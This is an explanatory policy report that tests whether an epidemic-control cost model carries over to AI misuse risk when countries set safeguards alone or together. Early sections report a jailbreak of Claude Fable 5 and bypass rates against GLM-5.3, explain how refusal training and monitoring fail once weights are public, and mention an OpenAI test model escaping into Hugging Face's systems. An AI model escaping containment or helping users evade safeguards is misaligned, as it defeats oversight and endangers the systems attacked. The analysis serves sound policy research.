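# Residual Risk from AI Misuse When Countries Set Safeguards Alone or Together: How Far the Epidemic Comparison Holds

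## The question and the terms it uses

AI misuse is the use of an AI model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or getting help making a weapon. Governments try to limit it by requiring safeguards from the companies that build the strongest models. A government's rules apply only where it has authority, but a model is a file that anyone who has it can send abroad. So a country that sets safeguards alone still faces some risk that its rules do not cover. A 2021 model of epidemic control seems to offer a ready answer to how large that risk is and whether countries acting together could eliminate it.

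Events in the summer of 2026 show how the problem arises. In June the United States government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company took both offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government based the order on a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. According to a column by the law firm Steptoe, the jailbreak got Fable 5 to flag security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could abuse a flaw. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). As conditions, Anthropic agreed to report malicious use, to work with the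 government on later releases and to search for weaknesses in its own security. The department's AI laboratory also tested the company's new safety filter.

Six weeks later Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the company's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5. It scored below Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests the harder step of turning a vulnerability into a working attack. Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners. After evaluating the model with them for two weeks, it published the model for anyone to download, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it freely, according to DeepLearning.AI's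 *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Researchers at Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 and found that it can build complete cyberattacks without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). So could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison of safeguards deserves some caution. The finding about GLM-5.3's ability has outside support. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3 first among downloadable models on cyber tasks, though six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

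The United States' conditions bind Anthropic, but the country still bears the risk from a person who gives up on Fable 5, downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on rented machines. If the United States and China had both promised in the spring to keep models of this ability from publication, and had kept the promise, Z.ai would have held GLM-5.3 back. A developer in a third country might still have published a similar model later. An agreement signed now would come too late for the copies of GLM-5.3 already on private disks.

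The two governments have so far agreed on less than that. In July 2026 both signed a statement of 21 Asia-Pacific economies backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel helps after an incident but does not determine what a developer may publish.

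### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion of them. A closed model's weights stay on its developer's machines, and people can use the model only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

Journalists and officials often call such models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoid the phrase because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. An outsider can then alter the model but not rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for misuse because they are enough to run the model and retrain it for another purpose.

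Anyone may download an open-weight model, but not everyone can run it. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones are now Chinese.

Publishing a model's weights also has considerable benefits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests models, notes that users can host an open-weight model privately without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it not to change or disappear. The lack of restrictions can also be useful. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems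 of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A rule against publishing weights would therefore take a useful tool away from defenders as well as attackers.

### Safeguards, and which of them survive publication

Developers of closed models use several safeguards at once. Most of these safeguards work on the service through which people reach the model, so they do not apply when someone runs a private copy.

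| Safeguard | How it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Stays in the weights, but anyone who holds them can often train it away |
| Monitoring | The developer watches its service for signs of misuse | Misses every privately run copy |
| Classifiers | Separate programs screen requests and answers and block harmful ones | Whoever runs a private copy can leave them out |
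| User bans | The developer closes the accounts of people who misuse the model | A private copy needs no account |
| Access checks | Users must register or prove who they are before they get the strongest abilities | Anyone can download the model |
| Repair and withdrawal | The developer strengthens weak safeguards or takes the model offline | Downloaded copies stay as they are |

Refusal training is thus the only item in the table that comes with the model file, and it gives little protection. When AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI (2026) adds that people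 who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreak prompts. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to harmless work, and standard tests often missed the change.

A licence that forbids harmful uses is a legal safeguard that still formally applies after a model is published, but it can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports of Chinese military use of models from the American company Meta, whose licence explicitly prohibited it.

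The developer therefore has to decide before release whether to publish, when, and how much dangerous ability to build in. Z.ai's access check lasted two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, and can keep that requirement for as long as they like.

### Residual risk and the reach of a government

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. In the American example, somebody may find a new jailbreak for Fable 5. A US resident may download GLM-5.3 and misuse it at home. An attacker abroad may use the same model against an American hospital without the model entering the country. Better safeguards at Anthropic reduce only the danger from Fable 5, and they may push some people towards GLM-5.3. Substitution is this switch by a would-be misuser from a safeguarded model to an unsafeguarded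 one from elsewhere. It need not cost more. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models of comparable skill.

A jurisdiction is the territory, people and companies that a government's rules can bind. Rules on open-weight models differ between jurisdictions. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed them in July 2025, a voluntary European code advised developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release. Chinese rules covered both kinds but dealt mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The United States had no enforceable rules specific to open-weight models. Its export order of June 2026 concerned closed models.

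Unilateral safeguards are measures that one jurisdiction applies to the developers, models and users within its reach, whatever others do. The conditions on Fable 5 are an example. Under coordinated control, several jurisdictions choose their measures jointly, and each takes into account the effects on the others. Two countries that pass similar laws are not necessarily coordinating in this sense, since each may have considered only the effects on itself.

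A government can also accept that a capability will spread and adapt to it. Adaptation means reducing the harm done by a capability that is already widely available, for example by repairing vulnerable software or keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach. Some of this work can start during the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the lag for cyber abilities was four to seven months. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

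This report is about harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Loss of control over AI systems raises different questions. OpenAI's escaped test model is a small example of such a loss of control.

### Terms from the study of epidemics

Incidence is the number of new events per unit of time, such as infections in an epidemic or harmful incidents in AI misuse. Stock is the number that exist at a given moment, such as people infected or copies of a capable model in circulation. If ten people a day catch an illness and each stays ill for eight days, the incidence is ten a day and the stock settles at eighty.

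With AI, the stock can be large even when nobody observes any incidents. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. His observation is a partial measure of incidence, since attackers have no reason to announce which model they used. It doesn't show how many copies exist or what people may do with them next year. For events too rare to count month by month, the useful measure is the hazard rate, the probability per year that a harmful event of a stated kind occurs.

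The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. If R is 2, 100 cases lead to 200 more, then 400. If R is 0.8, 100 cases lead to 80 more, then 64, and the outbreak dies out if no new cases arrive from outside. That condition matters for places with open borders, because people can bring in infections they acquired elsewhere, which are called imported cases. The AI counterpart of an imported case is less obvious. It could be a downloaded file, a foreign attacker or an attack launched from abroad.

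Elimination means no local transmission of a disease in one region, while eradication means none anywhere in the world, so no cases can be imported. A country that has eliminated measles still has to vaccinate, because travellers bring the virus back. Nobody needs routine vaccination against smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980.

### The epidemic result and what it takes for granted

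The result comes from *Lowest-cost virus suppression* (Janssen and Bar-Yam, 2021), written during the COVID-19 pandemic. A region that acts alone and expects infected travellers to keep arriving does best by holding cases at a low level above zero indefinitely, because shutting out the last few imported cases costs more than dealing with them. Regions that choose their policies together do best by bringing cases to zero, since none of them has to guard against imported cases from the others.

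The comparison with AI is appealing because capable models cross borders as viruses do, keeping every one of them out would be very expensive, and one country's lax safeguards create problems for others. Both sides of the policy dispute can also use the result. People who want international control can cite the finding that regions reach zero together, while those who expect no such agreement can cite the finding that a region acting alone accepts a little risk. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is closer to the second group. He told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious actors elsewhere from obtaining comparable capabilities.

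The mathematics transfers only if its premises do, and there are four to test.

- The border premise is that a region can cut its imports if it pays enough, by testing travellers, quarantining them or letting fewer in. For AI, the summary of Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, states that developers lose control once they publish weights and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.
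- The premise about incentives is that each region gains from its own control, so that a lax region raises its own costs along with its neighbours'. Countries might instead be in an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains, and prefers not to if the other does not.
- The premise of an attainable zero is that regions acting together can bring cases down to none and keep them there. Janssen and Bar-Yam cite countries that had done so with COVID-19.
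- The premise of a tolerable level is that a lone region can live with the few cases it accepts. In the epidemic model these are small outbreaks that health workers can contain by testing, tracing and isolating. In AI misuse, much depends on how bad a single incident can be.

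## What the epidemic model says about regions acting alone and together

In Janssen and Bar-Yam's model, a region pays both to stop infections from spreading at home and to keep infected travellers out. The cheapest policy is the one with the lowest combined cost. The argument is theoretical, in that Janssen and Bar-Yam work out which kind of policy the costs favour but don't fit the model to data from a real epidemic.

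### A region without imported cases

Suppose no infected travellers arrive. To hold cases steady, a region has to keep R at 1, whether it has ten new cases a day or ten thousand. Janssen and Bar-Yam assume that this gets harder and more expensive as more people are infected. Health workers can find and isolate most of the people met by ten new patients a day, but they can't keep up with ten thousand, so the government has to restrict everyone. A government willing to hold cases steady at a high level should therefore be even more willing to hold them at a lower one, where control is less expensive and fewer people fall ill. The same reasoning applies at each lower level, down to zero.

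Bar-Yam had made a similar argument six months earlier in *Minimizing economic costs for COVID-19* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2020), which compares two strategies. A country can eliminate community spread by keeping R below 1, then reopen and deal with imported outbreaks where they occur. Or it can ease restrictions sooner and hold R at 1 nationwide. Elimination costs more at the start because the strict period lasts longer, but holding R at 1 costs money every day until the epidemic ends. The paper concludes that elimination is worth it in almost all cases, even on purely economic grounds.

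These arguments compare one steady level of infection with another. They don't cover mitigation, in which a government slows the epidemic but lets it run until enough people are immune.

### A region with a border

The model also includes infected travellers, and I is the number who enter the region each day. The region can lower I with border measures, but their cost, c_b(I), rises as I falls. With no border measures, this cost is zero and I is at its highest.

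Each infected traveller who gets in may infect others, who infect others in turn, until the region's measures end the chain. The multiplier α (alpha) is the number of cases the region has to deal with for each infected traveller it lets in. Letting in I travellers a day therefore leads to αI cases a day. Suppressing transmission at that level costs c_T(αI), which rises with the number of cases. The region chooses I to make this sum as small as possible:

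c_T(αI) + c_b(I)

If the best I lies between a closed border and an open one, letting in slightly more infected travellers would raise the cost of suppression by as much as it would lower the border cost. In symbols, α × c_T′(αI) = −c_b′(I), where the prime marks the rate at which a cost changes and the minus sign reflects that the border cost falls as I rises.

Sometimes the costs don't balance at any level of border control, and the best policy is one of the two extremes, which mathematicians call corner solutions. The region should close its border if even the last infected traveller costs less to stop than to let in, and leave it open if even the easiest one to stop costs more. "Closed" here means that no infected traveller gets through, which a region might achieve with strict quarantine and no ban on travel.

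### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, with costs in thousands of dollars. With an open border, 10 infected travellers arrive each day. Each leads to 3 cases (α = 3), and suppression costs 10 per case. The border cost is 2(10 − I)², where I is the number of infected travellers who still arrive each day, so stopping one traveller a day costs 2, stopping five costs 50 and stopping all ten costs 200.

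| Infected travellers let in per day | Cases per day | Cost of suppression | Border cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (closed border) | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 162 | 192 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 75 | 112.5 | 187.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 (open border) | 30 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Letting in one more traveller adds 30 to the cost of suppression and saves 4(10 − I) at the border, where I is the number let in each day. The two amounts are equal when I is 2.5, which gives the lowest total cost, 187.5 a day.

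It costs only 12.5 a day less than a closed border, or about 6%. A small change in the assumptions can reverse that ranking. For example, closing the border would be cheaper if the region needed a standing team of contact tracers whenever it had any cases, and the team cost 15 a day.

Changing α can also move the optimum to zero. If each infected traveller leads to 4 cases, letting one in costs 40. Letting one in saves as much as 40 at the border only when I is 0, so the region should close its border, at a cost of 200.

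The best policy depends just as much on how the border cost changes as imports fall. Suppose α is 3 again, but stopping an infected traveller always costs the same, however many the region has already stopped. If that cost is above 30, letting each traveller in costs less than stopping them, so the region should leave its border fully open. If it is below 30, the region should stop them all. Accepting a few cases is never better than both extremes when the cost per traveller is constant. It can be the best policy only if the border cost climbs steeply as imports approach zero.

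New Zealand's experience with COVID-19 offers some support for that assumption. In 2020 and 2021, everyone who arrived from abroad had to spend 14 days in a government quarantine facility. In *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies*, Plank, Sushames and colleagues (2025) estimate that the border closure cost NZ$33.8 million a day. Even so, they assume that about once every 150 days the virus got past the border and caused an outbreak serious enough to need local restrictions. They note that home quarantine would have cost less but let in more infections. This is consistent with border costs that rise as imported infections fall, but they estimated the cost of only one border policy, so their work doesn't show how steeply those costs rise.

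### Less than one case a day

The lowest-cost number of infected travellers for a region to let in can be less than one a day. In the example, it is 0.25 a day, or one every four days, when α is 3.9, and one every twenty days when α is 3.98. If health workers end each small outbreak quickly, such a region has no cases much of the time.

At that point, accepting a low level of cases is hard to distinguish from elimination. One serious outbreak every 150 days is a rate of less than 0.01 a day, and Plank and colleagues call New Zealand's strategy elimination. They acknowledge that the line between elimination and suppression isn't always clear, where suppression means holding R at about 1 with few cases.

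Later work by Bar-Yam's group treats elimination as something a region can maintain while infections keep arriving from outside. Siegenfeld, Piñeiro Orioli and colleagues (2024), in *Self-similarity in pandemic spread and fractal containment policies*, call elimination stable if outbreaks started by imported cases die out. Only places with an outbreak need restrictions, and the average cost is roughly proportional to how often infections arrive. A region acting alone can therefore aim to return to zero cases after each outbreak, even though it expects another.

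### Two regions

Janssen and Bar-Yam then consider two regions that get imported cases only from each other. Acting alone, each would accept a few cases. If both reach zero, they can drop their border measures, and in the example each would save 187.5 a day. They call this a paradox because the policy that looks cheapest to each region costs both more than necessary.

Janssen and Bar-Yam resolve this by considering what each region expects of the other. A region does best by accepting a few cases if it expects its neighbour to keep having them, but by aiming for zero if it expects its neighbour to reach zero, because it would then have no imported cases to stop. They conclude that a region should aim for zero if it expects its neighbour to act rationally. So a region that settles at a low level of cases does so because that is its best response to what it expects of its neighbour, not because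 the disease itself holds cases there.

In the worked example, cases fall from the low level to zero if both regions follow the same policy. The neighbour would then have 7.5 cases a day, so at most 7.5 infected people a day could arrive from there. If stopping n travellers still costs 2n², the lowest-cost response to 7.5 arrivals is to stop them all. With no imports in either direction, cases die out in both regions, and neither needs border measures any more.

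That good outcome depends on border measures costing less as fewer infected people try to enter. The cost of quarantine doesn't fall in this way, because healthy travellers have to go through it too. Suppose instead that the border cost depends on the share of infected travellers a region stops, and that half of each region's cases travel to the other. Stopping all infected travellers costs 200 a day, and stopping half costs 50. The two regions can then get stuck at about nine cases a day each. Between four and five infected people set out in each direction every day, and each region minimises its costs by stopping a third of those coming in. The rest cause enough new cases to keep each region at about nine a day. Each region's costs are then about 111 a day, whereas neither would have any costs if both had zero cases.

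A far-sighted region could still end the epidemic in both regions. It could close its border completely for some weeks, at 200 a day, and bring its own cases to zero. The neighbour would then have no imported cases, and its own would die out as well. After that, both could reopen. This works only because the model has just two regions. If a third region kept infecting the neighbour, the first would have to keep its border closed, at 200 a day, for as long as that went on.

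Siegenfeld and colleagues note that even one region that lets the disease spread freely can keep infecting the others and make elimination among them impossible. They advise the cooperating regions to restrict travel from that region and treat any cases that still get through as imports. A group of regions with an uncooperative neighbour is then in much the same position as a single region acting alone. Its members can stop guarding against each other, but they still have to guard their shared outer border.

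### Whether a lax neighbour is irrational

In an independent simulation, a lax neighbour made a strict country's controls less effective. Gutin, Hirano and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Social Distancing on the Reach of an Epidemic*, modelled two countries of 1,000 people each. People had about ten contacts at home, and on average only one person in ten had a contact abroad. One country limited everyone's daily contacts for 50 days while the other did nothing. In a simulated country with no neighbour, a limit of two contacts a day ended the epidemic in about 70% of runs. With the lax neighbour, infections kept arriving and even that limit worked less well. The paper shows only one run for each two-country setting, and it doesn't test border measures because the strict country never tries to control its border.

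Janssen and Bar-Yam call the lax neighbour's choice irrational because it raises the neighbour's own costs as well as everyone else's. The claim that lax behaviour hurts those who engage in it has some support. Abel and Panageas (2024), in *Are Zero-Covid Policies Optimal?*, modelled distancing and vaccination in a single population. In one version 18% of people ignored the rules. Infections rose as much as fivefold, and the people who ignored the rules contributed more than 60% of them, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Should the U.S. Aim for a Zero-COVID-19 Policy?*

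But a choice that raises your own infections can still be rational if caution would harm you more. Plank and colleagues calculated how much people would cut their activity if each correctly weighed their own losses and risk but ignored the risk to others. As a result of ignoring that risk, people cut their activity less than would be best for the population, and total losses were higher.

The same policy can also be cheap for one region and expensive for another. Martignoni, Arino and Hurford (2024), in *Is SARS-CoV-2 elimination or mitigation best?*, compared Canada's provinces. Newfoundland and Labrador has few ports of entry, few travellers and limited hospital capacity, so strict border rules cost it relatively little and protect it from a serious danger. Ontario and Quebec have large cities and a great deal of cross-border trade, and the paper's authors think mitigation may be cheaper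 there. If they are right, Ontario could have sound reasons to tolerate cases while Newfoundland paid to keep them out. When costs differ like this, the argument that both regions should expect each other to reach zero cases is much weaker. Such differences matter for AI too, since a country may profit from publishing a model that its neighbours would rather it had not published.

### Criticism of aiming for zero, and the replies

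Economists and epidemiologists have raised several objections to zero-case policies. The most basic is that keeping cases at zero may cost more than it is worth. Plank and colleagues compared elimination, suppression and mitigation for a country of five million people, using cost estimates from New Zealand. They assumed that an effective vaccine would arrive after 600 days and that the government would need no controls afterward.

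The cheapest strategy depends partly on how contagious the disease is. The measure of this is R0, the value of R at the start of an epidemic, before anyone is immune or takes precautions. At an R0 of 1.5, people have to cut their activity by only about 9% to hold R at 1, provided that health workers also trace and isolate cases. This costs about NZ$4 per person per day, by the model's equations. The border closure alone costs almost NZ$7, so suppression is cheaper than elimination. At an R0 of 3, people have to cut their activity by about 35%, which costs about NZ$21 a day, while elimination costs about NZ$11.50, including the occasional local lockdown. The finding for mild transmission goes against Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's claim that elimination wins in almost all cases.

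For an R0 above 1.5, mitigation was the cheapest policy when each infection cost less than about NZ$8,500 in illness, death and medical care. Plank and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 cost New Zealand between NZ$6,500 and NZ$12,000 per infection in 2020, so elimination was either close to the cheapest policy or clearly the cheapest. The wait for a vaccine also matters, because the cost of elimination grows every day, while the cost of mitigation levels off once the epidemic has passed through the population. This weakens the case for any policy that a government would have to keep up indefinitely.

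Abel and Panageas go further and question whether a government should aim for zero infections even where it could reach that goal. In their model, enough vaccination can eliminate the disease in the long run, but the best policy still leaves a few infections. UCLA Anderson Review explains that some virus may always survive among billions of people or in wild animals. If a government stopped vaccinating once cases seemed to be gone, people would be unprotected when the virus came back. It does better to keep vaccinating steadily and accept the remaining infections. In the model, these cause fewer than 100 extra deaths a year in a population the size of the United States. Wild animals carrying the virus would be a source of imported infections that no agreement between regions could eliminate.

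The low death toll depends on having a vaccine, which most people did not have when Janssen and Bar-Yam wrote in February 2021. There is also a technical reply. Plank and colleagues point out that in models built from differential equations, the number of infected people never reaches zero, so the disease flares up again whenever controls are lifted. A search for the cheapest policy in such a model can't select elimination, so they had to model it separately. Martignoni and colleagues warn that a related error can arise when researchers average many simulated epidemics whose outbreaks start on different days, because the average may never reach zero even though individual runs do.

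Another objection is that countries can't keep cases at zero. In *The End of the Elimination Strategy*, Blair, de Pasquale and colleagues (2022) credit New Zealand's policy with fewer deaths, a better economic recovery and looser rules at home than in other rich countries. But from September 2021, contact tracing and isolation no longer contained the virus, and the government moved towards suppression. According to Martignoni and colleagues, Newfoundland and Labrador eliminated the original virus and the Alpha and Delta variants but could not eliminate the more contagious Omicron.

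In the worked example, a more contagious virus moved the lowest-cost policy towards zero. These governments moved away from zero because more than α had changed. A more contagious variant gets past the border more often, so keeping imports low costs more, and each outbreak takes longer to end. By the time Omicron arrived, vaccines had also made the average infection much less dangerous, which lowered the cost of having cases.

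Supporters of elimination can answer that a government doesn't have to commit to zero cases forever. Martignoni and colleagues say that a region may reasonably eliminate a new disease while it learns how dangerous it is or waits for a vaccine. Plank and colleagues add that a government can usually switch from elimination to mitigation but can rarely go back. They also warn that if elimination fails before people are immune, the country may pay the full cost of mitigation on top of what it has already spent.

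None of these cost estimates tests the claim that regions acting together do best at zero. Abel and Panageas model only one population. Plank and colleagues assume that the disease keeps circulating abroad whatever the country does. They mention that countries controlled SARS worldwide in 2003, and suggest that the same may be possible for other diseases that are severe, only moderately contagious and rarely spread by people without symptoms.

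## How steady imports keep infection going, and what happened at real borders

In the cost model, each infected traveller a region lets in leads to α cases, and the worked example used an α of 3. The value of α depends on R, and the calculation that connects them also explains how imported cases can sustain a disease in a region where it would otherwise die out.

### Cases per generation

A generation is the time it takes an infected person to infect others. Suppose m infected people enter a region each generation, and each infected person there, traveller or resident, infects R others on average. The next generation then has R times the current number of cases, plus m.

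If m is 2 and R is 0.8, a region that starts with no cases has 2 in the first generation, 3.6 in the second and 4.88 in the third. A region that starts with 100 cases has 82 in the next generation and 67.6 in the one after. Both regions approach 10 cases. At that point, 10 people infect 8 others and 2 more cases arrive from outside, so the number stays at 10.

In general, the number of cases, C, stops changing when C = RC + m. Solving for C gives

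C = m / (1 − R)

With the same two imports and an R of 0.5, the region would settle at 4 cases per generation. Halving the imports halves the cases at any R below 1, but cases stay at zero only if the imports stop.

Following a single imported case gives the same result. That person infects R others on average, they infect R² in turn, and so on. The total, counting the traveller, is 1 + R + R² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1, and this is α. An α of 3 means that R is 2/3. The region in the example did best to close its border at an α of 4, which means that R is 3/4.

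In *How absolute is zero?*, Cohen, Moonen and colleagues (2010) derived the formula this way for malaria. They leave out the imported case itself, so they get R/(1 − R) local cases per import. An R of about 2/3 is realistic for some outbreaks. *Measles transmission during a large outbreak in California* gives a standard estimate of 0.66, which makes α about 2.9.

| R | Cases per import (α) | Cases per generation with 2 imports | Imported share of cases |
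|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 | 5% |

Small changes in R make a large difference as R approaches 1. If imports stay the same, raising R from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the number of cases.

These figures are averages, and most imported cases lead to fewer infections than the average. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, analysed 209 cases of monkeypox in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Of these people, 147 had caught the virus from animals, which are comparable to imported cases, and the rest from other people. R was 0.30, so each infection from an animal led to about 1.4 cases on average, including the first. But roughly four in five led to no further case, while the longest chains reached six people. A region with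 few imports can likewise have no cases for months, even though its long-run average is above zero.

### Telling imports from local spread

Two regions might each have 10 cases per generation, one with 2 imports and an R of 0.8, the other with 9 imports and an R of 0.1. Lowering R by 0.1 would reduce cases by a third in the first region, to 6.7, but only to 9 in the second. The second region would gain far more from stopping travellers than from lowering R. A government that knows only its total number of cases can't tell which situation it is in.

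Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith describe a real example of this problem, in which monkeypox cases later rose 20-fold. The cause may have been that 20 times as many people were catching the virus from animals, with R no higher than before. If infections from animals had instead stayed the same, R would have had to rise from 0.30 to about 0.97, and the virus would have been close to spreading on its own.

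Because imports are a share 1 − R of all cases in the steady state, health officials can estimate R by finding out where people caught the disease. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* uses this method for 2014 to 2016. Between 2015 and 2016, imported cases fell from 115 to 9, and total cases fell from roughly 550 to 90. The imported share fell from 21% to 10%, so the estimate of R rose from 0.79 to 0.90. The drop in total cases therefore does not show that Iran had become better at stopping local spread. With only nine imports in 2016, the rise in the estimate may be due to chance.

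The estimate for all three years was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.97. At the lower end of that range each import leads to about 3 cases, and at the upper end to about 33. Even a country with good records may therefore be unsure how much reducing imports further would achieve.

### When R is above 1

The formula doesn't apply when R is 1 or more. If R is exactly 1, two imports per generation raise the number of cases by two each generation, without limit. If R is 1.2, the same imports lead to about 50 cases by the tenth generation and 370 by the twentieth. Growth continues until enough people are immune or new restrictions bring R down. A region can therefore accept a few cases indefinitely only if it keeps R below 1.

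When R is above 1, border measures mainly affect when an epidemic starts. According to *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, the chance that n imported infections all die out is 1/Rⁿ. With an R of 1.5, one import has a two-thirds chance of dying out, but ten have less than a 2% chance of all doing so. Cutting imports from ten a month to one makes an epidemic much less likely in any given month, but after ten months the region has faced the same total risk as in one month at the higher rate.

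Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, modelled one place that exports infections to another. In the model, total infections in the importing community are proportional to imports, with a multiplier of 1/(1 − R), when R there is below 1, but when R is above 1 the epidemic is nearly the same size however many infected people arrive. Without travel measures, an average of 0.7% of the community caught the disease at an R of 0.5, compared with 49.4% at an R of 1.5.

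A complete travel ban could still prevent most infections at an R of 1.5 if it came early enough. If the government waited for the first detected case at home, the ban began on average at about day 73, and 13.3% of people still caught the disease. Acting after 60 detected cases in the exporting country worked better than acting after one at home, because other infected travellers have often arrived unnoticed by the time officials detect a local case.

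### Evidence from Ireland, Zanzibar and Ontario

People cross freely between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, but the two governments set their COVID-19 restrictions separately. In autumn 2020 the Republic responded sooner to rising cases, and Northern Ireland had one of the highest infection rates in the world. Ahmed, May and colleagues (2021), in *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?*, compared the Republic's five border counties with its other 21 over 52 weeks from March 2020. The border counties had 60.4 confirmed cases per 1,000 people, against 47.8 in the Republic as a whole.

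Ahmed and colleagues attributed between 7,186 and 9,611 cases in the border counties to weaker control in Northern Ireland, depending on which other differences between counties they adjusted for. That is 26% to 35% of all cases in those counties and 3% to 4% of the national total. Infections that spread further into the Republic would add to these figures.

The main doubt is whether something else about the border counties explains the difference. To check, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the analysis using the latitude of each county's main town instead of its border status, assuming that being further north affects infections only through closeness to Northern Ireland. The estimates were slightly higher. But this method would not reveal whether northern counties differ in some other way that matters for infections. One border county, Leitrim, did not have high case numbers. The data also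 don't separate people who caught the virus across the border from those they then infected at home, so α can't be estimated from them.

Zanzibar, a group of islands off mainland Tanzania, is closer to the steady situation the formula describes. Malaria there fell after 2000 but has persisted at a low level since about 2007. In *Modelling the impact of interventions on imported, introduced and indigenous malaria infections* (2023), Das, Hetzel and colleagues simulated the two main islands using survey data on infections and travel. They put R at 0.95 on Pemba and 0.74 on Unguja, so malaria should eventually die out on both without imported infections.

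Only 4% of new infections among Pemba's residents, and 18% among Unguja's, were imported. Even so few imports can keep malaria going, since at an R of 0.95 the formula predicts an imported share of just 5%. For Unguja it predicts 26%. The simulation's figure is lower partly because infected visitors also start chains of infection on the islands but don't count as imported cases.

The formula also nearly matches the simulation's results when control improves. Halving local transmission in the simulation reduced infections by 89% on Pemba and 62% on Unguja, compared with about 90% and 59% from the formula. Treating 90% of infected travellers in the simulation reduced locally acquired infections by 85% and 89%, respectively.

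Eliminating malaria was much harder. Das and colleagues defined elimination as three years in which nobody caught malaria locally, except directly from an imported case or an infected visitor. Even with treatment for every infected traveller, only 24% of simulations for Unguja and 1% of those for Pemba reached this goal within 40 years. At an R of 0.95, malaria declines by only about a tenth a year at the rates in the model, even without imports. The share of simulations reaching elimination rose to 71% for Unguja and 31% for Pemba when mainland transmission fell by 30% and the islands had the strongest programme of finding and treating cases. Das and colleagues conclude that Zanzibar can reach very low incidence but is unlikely to eliminate malaria unless it can treat or prevent all infections from the mainland.

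These are projections, and the result for Pemba is sensitive to R, whose confidence interval extends to 1.00. At that value malaria could persist without any imports. But a more detailed model of southern Zambia supports the same conclusion. Gerardin, Bever and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of reactive case detection for malaria elimination*, simulated individual households there and found that elimination depended strongly on reducing imported infections, in areas of both low and high transmission.

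Imports also affect which of two connected areas should attempt elimination first. Chitnis, Schapira and colleagues (2018), in *Mathematical analysis to prioritise strategies for malaria elimination*, considered the case where there is only enough money to attempt elimination in one area at a time. The area that goes first has to deal with cases imported from the second until the second is also free of malaria. When transmission was low in both, starting with the worse-affected area cost less overall, because the imported cases then came from the area with less malaria.

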